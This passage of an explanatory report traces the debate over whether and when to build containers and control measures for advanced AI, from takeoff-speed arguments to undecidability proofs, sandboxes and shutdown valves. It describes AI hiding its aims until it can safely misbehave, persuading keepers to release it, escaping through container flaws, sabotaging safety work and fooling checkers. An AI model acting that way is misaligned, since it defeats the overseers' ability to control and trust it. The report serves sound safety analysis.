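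Insurance is the weakest part of the argument, because an insurer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the insurer owns. Hanson admitted that the usual methods sometimes fail, as in wars and revolutions, and that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. He thought that keeping humans in charge of all future generations would be very hard, and that it wasn't obviously worth trying.

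### What people in the year 1000 could have done

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 asking people to start work on nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. Those people would have known far too little to help, which is an extreme case of the nearsightedness Ord described. Hanson argued that useful preparation usually starts from a concrete design rather than an abstract description.

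Hanson also wrote in 2022 that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, would pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5 percent a year, for example, a million dollars doubles in about 14 years and becomes more than 130 million in a century.

His interviewers suggested that people could at least build up a field of AI safety researchers. Hanson replied that this makes sense only shortly before anyone needs the field. He also worried that the public would learn to dismiss early alarms as fearmongering and might then ignore a real one. But he accepted, in an online discussion, that a few people should keep watch on any future problem and tell everyone else when they see it coming.

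Hanson's case for waiting depends on how far away AI is, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century off. He had based this in 2012 on AI researchers' own estimates of how much progress they had made. Surveys typically gave 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted them because respondents gave about twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs. That is a fair criticism of the surveys, though it doesn't show that the longer answer is right. Forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. If AI was only 10 or 15 years away in 2019, Hanson's own rule would have favored building the field at once, since a field can easily take that long to build.

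### The exception: a sudden local jump

Hanson accepted that one scenario, which he and Yudkowsky called "foom", would justify an early start. In it, a small team's AI makes a big improvement to its own design and uses that improvement to find more. Within hours to months, it becomes better than the rest of the world put together at some key task, such as stealing or inventing. Law and competition could not restrain it, so safety would depend on its initial design. Foom requires one project that starts out tiny to overtake everyone else combined. Machines could become very smart, even soon, or the whole economy could speed up, without that happening.

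In the interview, Hanson explained why it matters whether human-level AI could arrive suddenly. If it could appear all at once, and would take two centuries on average, there would be about a 1 in 200 chance of it next year, which he considered high enough to act on. But if it required a great many small steps, the date might vary by only 10 percent either way, and it would not arrive for about 180 years.

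Hanson thought AI was much more likely to advance in small steps than in large jumps. He pointed out that the few most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small fraction of its citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a noticeable jump, but said it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He would reconsider if shown single innovations that had greatly improved a whole system, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

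Even if Hanson was right that progress comes in small steps, predicting when highly capable AI will arrive requires knowing how many steps are left, and he said in the same interview that nobody had a good idea of how much research remained. It could therefore arrive soon even if progress is gradual.

### Wei Dai's other reasons for urgency

The computer engineer Wei Dai drafted a reply to Hanson in August 2017 and later posted it on the forum LessWrong. He listed four reasons to work urgently on alignment even if no single AI takes over the world:

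- Property rights will probably not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if many AIs share the power.
- Alignment makes AI costlier to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs may gain control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligence may follow soon after human-level AI, and people would then need an equally capable aligned AI to protect their beliefs and values from manipulation.

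These reasons support early work on goals more than on containers. A container around one company's AI does little to stop thousands of other AIs from gradually and legally acquiring the economy. But Dai's point about cost does apply to containment, because an expensive container puts its user at the same disadvantage.

In the discussion below Dai's post, Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not time. If so, a large effort after the warning could replace a long one before it. Other commenters doubted this. One guessed that a software project's output grows only with the logarithm of the number of programmers, and another wrote that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Dai added that AI safety was short of talented people, not money, and that a researcher who waits does not create more researchers for later.

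More money could probably speed up some of the work on containment, but not all of it. A well-funded company can hire ten teams to attack a container at once, but its engineers still have to fix the flaws those teams find before anyone can test the fixes.

Dai conceded that he didn't know of a really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades. Hanson was much more certain that it would not. When Dai quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15 percent chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years, and 35 percent within twenty, Hanson called the figures "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them.

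### A gradual takeoff can still be fast

Christiano agreed with Hanson that foom was unlikely. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and that the worse one will already transform the world. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

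"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's scenario, in which the economy doubles in four years. That takes growth of 19 percent a year, whereas Hanson put the current doubling time at 15 years, which means growth of about 5 percent. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so the same takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

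A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still give little warning. In a discussion below *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he considered a world in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the figures are:

| Time | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI matches humans | 1% | 1% |
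| 3 years before | 4% | 2% |
| 2 years before | 11% | 7% |
| 1 year before | 33% | 20% |
| AI matches humans | 100% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 300% | 100% |

If human output also grows a little, total output more than doubles in the four years before AI matches humans, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Someone watching only economic growth would see nothing unusual until about two years before that point. If a container took six years to build, engineers would have to start when AI output was about 0.14 percent of human output to finish by the time AI matched humans.

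Hanson observed in 2022 that AI made up less than 5 percent of the economy and still had "quite a long way to go". Starting at 5 percent of human output, AI would match humans in less than three years if its output tripled every year, but would take more than 16 years if it grew by 20 percent a year. A small share is therefore reassuring only if growth is slow. But engineers would probably notice dangerous abilities in a laboratory before those abilities affected the economy.

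In that discussion, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was on cases close to his boundary, so he had not adopted the foom view. A model by the AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson gave a similar picture. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

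Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that a slower takeoff leaves more time for work that must be done in sequence and makes it more likely that many AIs share power, in which case one failure matters less. Christiano's kind of slow takeoff offers some of both advantages, but it may end before engineers can build and review a strong container unless they have already started.

Yudkowsky objected that gradual progress might not produce any useful warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he imagined an AI that can hide from its operators 95 percent of what its actions mean. It expects to get caught if it misbehaves, so it behaves well, and the operators conclude that it is safe. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything has no such reason to behave, so a small improvement in ability leads to a sudden change in behavior. He also noted that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of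 the human brain's "tech" but nothing like 10 percent of our impact on the environment.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful. That is a good reply about economic impact, but it doesn't address concealment. If Yudkowsky is right about concealment, people who wait for misbehavior may see none until it is too late. They would have to treat growing ability as the warning sign, which is how capability thresholds work.

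### Shapira's reply

After the release of ChatGPT, Hanson restated his position in *AI risk, again* (2023). He extrapolated from earlier changes in economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. He predicted that sometime in the next few centuries the economy would go through a transition of about a decade, probably because of AI, and would then double every few months or faster. He thought ten years was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal whether AI systems were out of line with their owners' goals.

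The entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied the same month in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He asked what justified applying the trend. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, he argued, we would work out the effects of the blast, and knowing that past economic changes took years would not help. He wanted people to reason the same way about what a superintelligent machine could do.

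Shapira accepted that people in 1500, the date Hanson had used in place of the year 1000, could have done little to prepare for controlling twentieth-century organizations. But he argued that nobody in 1500 expected something far more intelligent than any group of humans to arrive within a decade or two, and probably drive them extinct if they failed to control it. He also thought the comparison with firms broke down because AI would become much smarter than any firm.

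Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira kept assuming an AI already far ahead of everyone. He argued that the intelligence it had by then could not explain why its owners had failed to notice and control its early growth. He also complained that Shapira rejected historical trends without offering another basis for estimating the speed of change.

Both complaints are fair. An AI has to pass through weaker stages first, when a modest container is most likely to hold. But owners can notice early growth only if they are measuring it. Another commenter pointed out that companies in 2023 had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run if a model scored too high. Somebody has to build these tools before the growth begins, so even Hanson's plan needs some early work.

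### When early work beats late work

Hanson and his critics argued without a formula, but an example invented for this report shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an engineer can do one unit of work either now or after a warning. Work done now keeps only a fraction d of its value, because some of it will not suit the AI that arrives. Work done later keeps its full value, but only if the warning comes in time, which has probability q. The expected value is d for early work and q for late work, so working early is better when d is greater than q.

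If q is 0.5 and d is 0.1, late work is five times as valuable as early work. This roughly describes a container designed for one imagined kind of AI, such as Chalmers's virtual world. If d is 0.6 and q is unchanged, early work is slightly more valuable, at 0.6 to 0.5. This fits more general work, such as hardened operating systems, methods for attacking a container to see whether it holds, and standards that specify results.

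The value of q depends on how long the remaining work takes. On the assumption that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave tentative odds for how long AI would take to go from 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them. He put the chance at 25 percent for under a year, 50 percent for under three years and 80 percent for under ten. If the 20 percent mark is the warning and the 100 percent mark is the deadline, the example gives these results:

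| Time the job takes after the warning | q | If d = 0.1 | If d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 | Wait | Wait |
| 3 years | 0.5 | Wait | Start early |
| 10 years | 0.2 | Wait | Start early |

So even durable work can wait if it is quick, whereas very specialized work should wait in all three cases.

Hanson would add that the money saved by waiting grows. If each unit saved becomes g units, early work has to exceed a threshold of q × g. Fifteen years of 5 percent annual growth makes g about 2, so with q at 0.5 the threshold rises to 1, and even work that never goes out of date is no better than waiting. But this assumes that doubling the money doubles the amount of useful work, which Dai doubted. If doubling the money buys only 20 percent more useful work, the threshold is 0.6, and general containment work does as well as waiting.

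### Does AI speed up AI research?

A fast takeoff is more likely if AI can do the research that improves AI. There was little direct evidence about this when Hanson wrote his 2022 essay, but AI companies have since begun to measure it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reported that AI at least collaborated closely in more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

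If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with much of the rest, or lower, because the work Claude leads still takes time. There is no standard method for such estimates, and Anthropic used AI to rate work done by AI, which it acknowledged is a risk.

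OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. In one breakdown, agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that part of the overall rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

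People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers who handled the main stage of its training credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

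AI has done less well on tests of open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) notes that agents now make progress on AI research benchmarks, but that these cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

The essay instead describes a test in which agents received the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents still showed serious failures of judgment.

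AI is therefore taking over much of the work of AI research while still doing badly at some of its hardest parts. This fits Hanson's account of small steps fairly well, and two rival companies are reporting large gains at once, not one tiny project overtaking the world. But going from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is much faster than Hanson's timeline would suggest. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in October 2026 that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

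Ord also doubted in July 2026 that self-improvement would cause an explosion. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he argued that coding may not be what holds research back, because researchers also have to choose experiments, find the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. Even if an AI could do all this, rising complexity or some fundamental limit might eventually slow its progress. Yet he said he could not rule out explosive progress within nine months.

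Ord thought a temporary acceleration would be dangerous too. The company that started it could gain a lead equal to many years of ordinary progress, which would weaken the competition Hanson relied on. Research on AI's abilities might speed up more than research on its safety. An AI with hidden aims could also pass them to the successor it was helping to design.

His remaining worry was that society would lose its chance to learn from smaller accidents. Ord gave the example of five years' progress in a single year. At the ordinary pace, an accident five years before a container was needed would leave time to build one that takes three years. If the same progress took only one year, engineers would be two years from finishing the container when they needed it.

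## 2021: whether a far more capable system can be contained at all

Building a container early is pointless if no container can hold an AI far more capable than the people guarding it. Yudkowsky had long thought that none could, because he expected such an AI to persuade people to release it. In January 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and four colleagues published what looked like a mathematical proof of the same conclusion. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they argued that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can compute.

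### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell from the code which a program will do. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a new program that takes another program's code, uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When the new program is given its own code, it runs forever if the procedure's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure is wrong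 either way, so it can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and build a larger program, HaltHarm, that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
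3. T can't hurt anyone in isolation, so HaltHarm causes harm if T stops and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program as part of its own. They called a machine "containable" only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Their definition thus includes prediction, and a box that lets nothing out doesn't meet it. They objected that complete isolation would give up the machine's enormous benefits.

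The published paper is more cautious than its title. An earlier version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), called containment impossible. The 2021 text calls only "total" containment impossible, and adds that an approximate test could work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Iyad Rahwan, a coauthor, was less hopeful in the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. He said that people might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable.

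### What the proof leaves open

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The response accepts that nobody can write a checker that works for all programs, but points out that engineers only need to check particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

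The reply also questions the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs. Its designers could build it not to, and it would have little reason to run programs that don't help with its task. In an online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a co-author of the reply added that the original argument, if sound, would mean that nobody could show anything about any program. CSER still accepted that complex programs could have consequences that people neither intend nor foresee.

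A container can also limit what a program does without predicting its behavior. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no finite set of checkable rules can certify every program that will never take some forbidden action. But a monitor can detect the action when it happens and intercept it at that moment. Perfect prediction is possible over a limited time, but for some programs it takes about as long as running them for that time, so engineers might as well run them in a sandbox and block the forbidden action.

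Programs that defeat a quick check are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. In Pérez-Acle's tests on 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But someone could always write a program to fool any checker that used less than the full time limit. An AI trying to get out would look for such programs, so the results on random ones are not very reassuring.

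In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved limits on an AI agent without assuming anything about its behavior. They studied the software that carries out an agent's requests, such as sending data or deleting a file. Their computer-checked proof allows for any request the software can accept, and shows that the software never carries out a forbidden one. This holds whatever the AI's ability or goals, provided that every effect on the outside world passes through this software. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the underlying operating system or hardware. It also doesn't cover deception, so an AI could still send a permitted message that persuades someone to release it.

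The meaning of "contained" is also in dispute. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that whether a machine is contained depends on how it computes as well as on what it outputs. For example, a machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory could read the secret. A standard theorem about programs' outputs doesn't apply to this stricter definition, so Fox thinks no one has yet proved that a perfect test for containment is impossible. Fox still expects it to be impossible, partly because a machine might persuade someone to reprogram it. The objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm argument, which doesn't use the theorem.

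### The range in which a container is useful

Even if a container doesn't have to be perfect, it may hold only systems too weak to be dangerous without it. Containment matters when an AI is capable enough to be dangerous if unconfined but not capable enough to escape.

Suppose that, on an imaginary scale, AI becomes dangerous at 100. An ordinary container holds up to 110, while one that engineers have spent years designing holds up to 130. The time AI spends in the useful range is the width of the range divided by the speed of growth:

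| Growth in ability | Time with the ordinary container | Time with the better container |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 2 years | 6 years |
| 20 points a year | 6 months | 18 months |
| 60 points a year | 2 months | 6 months |

If researchers need a year with AI in this range to learn how to give it safe goals, the ordinary container gives them enough time at the slowest speed. At 20 points a year, only the container improved by early design work does, and at the fastest speed neither does. Nobody knows how long the research would take, so extra time has some value at any speed. If the ordinary container failed at 90, it would have no useful range, and early work would help only if it raised that limit past 100.

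Width also matters because ability may rise in jumps from one model to the next. With jumps of 25 points and a random starting point, there is only a 40 percent chance that any model lands in a range 10 points wide. If none does, developers go straight from a model that needs no container to one that the container can't hold. A 30-point range is wider than the jump, so at least one model must land in it.

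No such scale exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a "capability-control gap" between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, but notes that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure. A single number would also hide differences between skills. An AI might be good enough at hacking to break a software container but too poor at persuasion to fool its keepers.

People may have more time to respond than the growth in AI's abilities suggests. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to argue that greater intelligence reduces wasted searching but doesn't remove the time needed for essential experiments. Compulsory approvals slow down even a very intelligent system. This is more reassuring if an AI's plan needs a factory or a laboratory than if the AI is trying to escape from a computer,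 because digital experiments can be very quick.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar range in the essay *AI for AI safety*, published in March 2025. In Carlsmith's "sweet spot", AI can greatly improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. A better container is one such countermeasure, so it would raise the range's upper limit. Carlsmith was unsure whether people would benefit from a sweet spot, and especially whether it would last long, but suggested that developers concentrate any effort to hold back AI's capabilities there. If they can stop there, how fast capabilities grow matters much less, though they have to know where the range ends.

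### Goals, abstention or more time

People who doubt that containment can last draw different conclusions from that doubt. Sawsan Haider argues that resources should not go to complete containment, citing several impossibility results, including the halting problem. But Haider rejects complete control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and a temporary container needs neither.

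Working on goals instead of containment assumes that someone can specify safe goals and confirm that an AI has them before it can do great harm. This approach has no mathematical advantage over containment. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of proof to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They recommend building alignment into the system's architecture and guaranteeing that the system always halts. This resembles CSER's answer about containment, since designers would build a system they can check instead of seeking a test that works for every possible system.

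Another conclusion is that developers should not build such systems. This requires every capable developer to abstain for as long as the danger lasts, including those who think their own containers are good enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls slowing AI development "politically contentious", but it also calls the solution to alignment technically uncertain. Developers would also need to recognize when a system was about to become that capable. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general test can identify superintelligence, but tests of particular systems could still be good enough to enforce a limit on capability. Even then, developers would want containers for systems just below the limit, in case the tests had underestimated them.

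The remaining conclusion is that developers should use containment to buy time, as Yampolskiy hoped to do. Its supporters must assume that the useful range exists, that developers will notice when they approach its upper end, and that somebody will use the time well. Carlsmith wants AI itself to do much of the work, for example by strengthening computer security, which could raise the container's limit further. But then people also have to trust the AI's work, and Carlsmith counts deliberate sabotage among the most serious concerns. A computer can check a proof that code meets its specification, but an AI's theory of how its own mind works is much harder to check and might be subtly wrong, by accident or on purpose.

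The conclusion about buying time gives the strongest reason to design containers early. Buying time can be combined with work on goals, and a pause while AI is in the useful range would give that work more time.

### When shutdown depends on goals

*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) treats the ability to stop or override a system as separate from alignment, and as most important when alignment is uncertain. But if the AI can interfere with its off switch, people need the AI to be willing to let them use the switch, and that willingness depends on its goals.

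Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses a scheme that depends on the AI having shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its secondary one. Developers put the AI in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between the two. Any ability that would worry them should also let the AI out of the inner sandbox. For example, the AI could get out by solving a puzzle that requires a sophisticated understanding of people, which might also help it manipulate them. The AI therefore does useful work unless it is dangerously capable, in which case it reaches the switch and turns itself off.

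Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

- Every dangerous level of ability has a lower level below it that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before trying anything stronger.
- That AI chooses to leave the inner sandbox and press the switch immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

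The third assumption requires developers to reliably give an AI a goal, which many supporters of early containment think nobody can yet do. Being shut down is a simpler goal to describe than human values, but the description still has to rule out destroying the world as a way to achieve it. Training might also produce an AI that only appears to have the goal. If the AI stays in the inner sandbox, its developers can't tell whether it is too weak to leave or has no goal that would lead it to leave.

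Containment therefore depends partly on the AI's goals. Engineers can build the outer sandbox and the switch without knowing what the AI wants, but the safety valve works only if the AI wants to use it. Conitzer presents the valve as an addition to other protections and warns that people could defeat it. After an AI switched itself off, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, and repeat this until it did its job instead of switching itself off. By then it might be capable enough to break out of the outer sandbox too.

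## 2023 to June 2026: language models renew the dispute

Until late 2022, both sides were arguing about a hypothetical machine. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People could now argue about whether a real product was an early form of the machine they feared. In May 2023, researchers and company heads, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, publicly compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war.

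### LeCun's cat and the jet engine

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe. TechSpot reported in June 2023 that he compared the question to asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said AI might become as powerful as a rat's brain, but people could still switch off the computers it ran on, and "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

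LeCun gave the argument in full in May 2024, in a post on X that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces. He was answering Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI. Leike had just resigned and said that people urgently needed to figure out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. Before anyone called this urgent, LeCun wrote, there should at least be "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He thought people were confusing language models' superhuman ability to store and retrieve knowledge with intelligence. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* lists what he thought a cat has and AI lacks: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning.

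LeCun then imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that such aircraft would have been hard to make safe before anyone had invented the turbojet or flown the Atlantic non-stop, and that decades of careful engineering and refinement had since made long-haul jets very safe. He expected AI to develop the same way. It would take years to become as smart as a cat and more years to match a person, and its developers would make it safer as they made it smarter.

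This argument is stronger than Ng's comparison with overcrowding on Mars because it explains why early work would fail. If safety comes from refining a design, nobody can do much safety work before the design exists.

The comparison with a cat is less helpful, because a container has to stop a system from doing particular things, and a system can be good at finding flaws in software even if it understands a room much less well than a cat does. The Claude models that got into real computer systems in July 2026 would presumably have failed LeCun's test.

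### What aviation safety needed to know

LeCun's history contains an error that barely affects his argument, since John Alcock and Arthur Brown had flown the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. The dates of the turbojet matter more. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one in January 1930, the year LeCun used in 2023 as his example of a time before turbojets. A jet aircraft first flew in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Engineers therefore had 22 years between Whittle's design and the first paying passengers.

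The Comet's designers still missed a fatal flaw, and two of the planes broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin cracked from metal fatigue. Nobody could have run that test in 1925, which supports LeCun. But engineers had studied metal fatigue in railway axles in the nineteenth century, and the British institutions that grounded the Comet and investigated the crashes were older than the jet engine.

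Some aviation safety work therefore had to wait for the jet, but some could be done earlier. The comparisons with containment in the last column are rough.

| Part of aviation safety | Did it need the jet's design? | Similar work on containment |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents | No | Setting permissions, reviewing containers and reporting incidents |
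| Air traffic rules | Mostly no, though faster aircraft needed revised rules | Standards for connecting AI agents to other systems |
| The general science of metal fatigue | No | Knowledge of how software isolation fails |
| Finding the weak points in the Comet's cabin | Yes | Testing a container with a particular model inside |
| Engine casings that catch broken turbine blades | Yes | Alarms that read a particular model's internal workings |

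The United States passed its first major law on licensing and certifying civil aviation in 1926, so the person LeCun imagines worrying in 1925 would have been on time for the work in the first row but far too early for the work in the last two.

Airlines could also learn from the Comet because its crashes killed 56 people and left everyone else able to ground the fleet. Leveson's contrast between airliners and missiles also applies to AI. Jet airliners entered service 13 years after the first jet flight, whereas an AI company can almost immediately put a new model into a product with hundreds of millions of users.

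LeCun has since become even more critical of language models. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he saw them as essentially a dead end and called the industry's bet that they would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He favors AI that learns a world model, which lets it predict the results of its actions. If he is right, engineers who design containers around the peculiarities of language models are wasting much of their effort, as Ord's argument about nearsightedness would suggest. A container that only controls network connections and permissions would still be useful.

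But by then LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised more than $1 billion. He said an AI could use a world model for planning, one of the abilities that Russell argues give a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. This looks like at least a hint of a design, so by LeCun's own rule some safety work on it could begin. He might reply that a research program is still far from a working engine.

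Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* disputes an article by Andrea Miotti that calls for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. LeCun's aircraft comparison is a weaker argument against such a treaty than against early engineering. Governments can forbid something without knowing how to make it safe, although they have to define what they are forbidding, which is hard without a design. In aviation, a major treaty came before jet airliners and still governs them. This was the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up an international body to write and revise technical standards. The Persuasion article rejects a ban on superintelligence because a ban might block the tools people need against other disasters, such as new vaccines, but it still calls it a priority to develop the expertise to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems.

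### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a broader case against urgency in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. They expected AI's abilities to keep growing, perhaps indefinitely, but thought its effects on the world would take decades.

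They divided progress into inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use those products, and spreading that use through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Electricity's benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

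Safety concerns further slow the spread of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such failures to keep people cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separated capability from power, by which they meant the ability to change one's surroundings. They argued that people who fear superintelligence try to align AI because those people assume a sufficiently capable system will gain power. Their own aim was to prevent capable systems from gaining that power. Their suggested methods include giving each system only the access it needs, adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically at preset limits, and making its actions reversible.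 The first two, at least, are containment in the technical sense. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with the early advocates of containment about the method but disagree with them about the urgency.

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard" and would not require scientific breakthroughs. They thought many of the limits on an AI's power should be external, so that the AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. Chalmers and Yampolskiy had also wanted external limits, but thought it very hard to make them hold against a superintelligence.

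Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident partly because they doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI would be largely unable to escape by persuasion, the route that most worried Yudkowsky. They pointed out that participants in existing tests of AI persuasion had little or nothing to lose. In one, participants risked at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that a better test would support their prediction. An AI could also escape through a flaw in its container without persuading anyone.

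Narayanan and Kapoor answered the paperclip story by arguing that an AI has to earn its responsibilities. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to run. This argument works for an AI that misunderstands instructions openly, but Yudkowsky worried about one that behaves well until it can safely stop. Narayanan and Kapoor called such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and argued that developers can examine an AI's inner workings and use other AI to help detect it. Calling it an engineering problem does not settle the point in dispute, which is whether those methods will keep up with more capable models.

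### An asteroid that missed

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon removed the uncertainty.

Russell had used an asteroid to argue for starting early. The two examples are compatible, because measuring first makes sense if the results will arrive in time to act on them. The astronomers needed only weeks to measure, and the possible impact was seven years away. If a trustworthy container takes six years to build, research on misalignment has to produce a clear answer more than six years before anyone needs the container. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say when they expected a clear answer.

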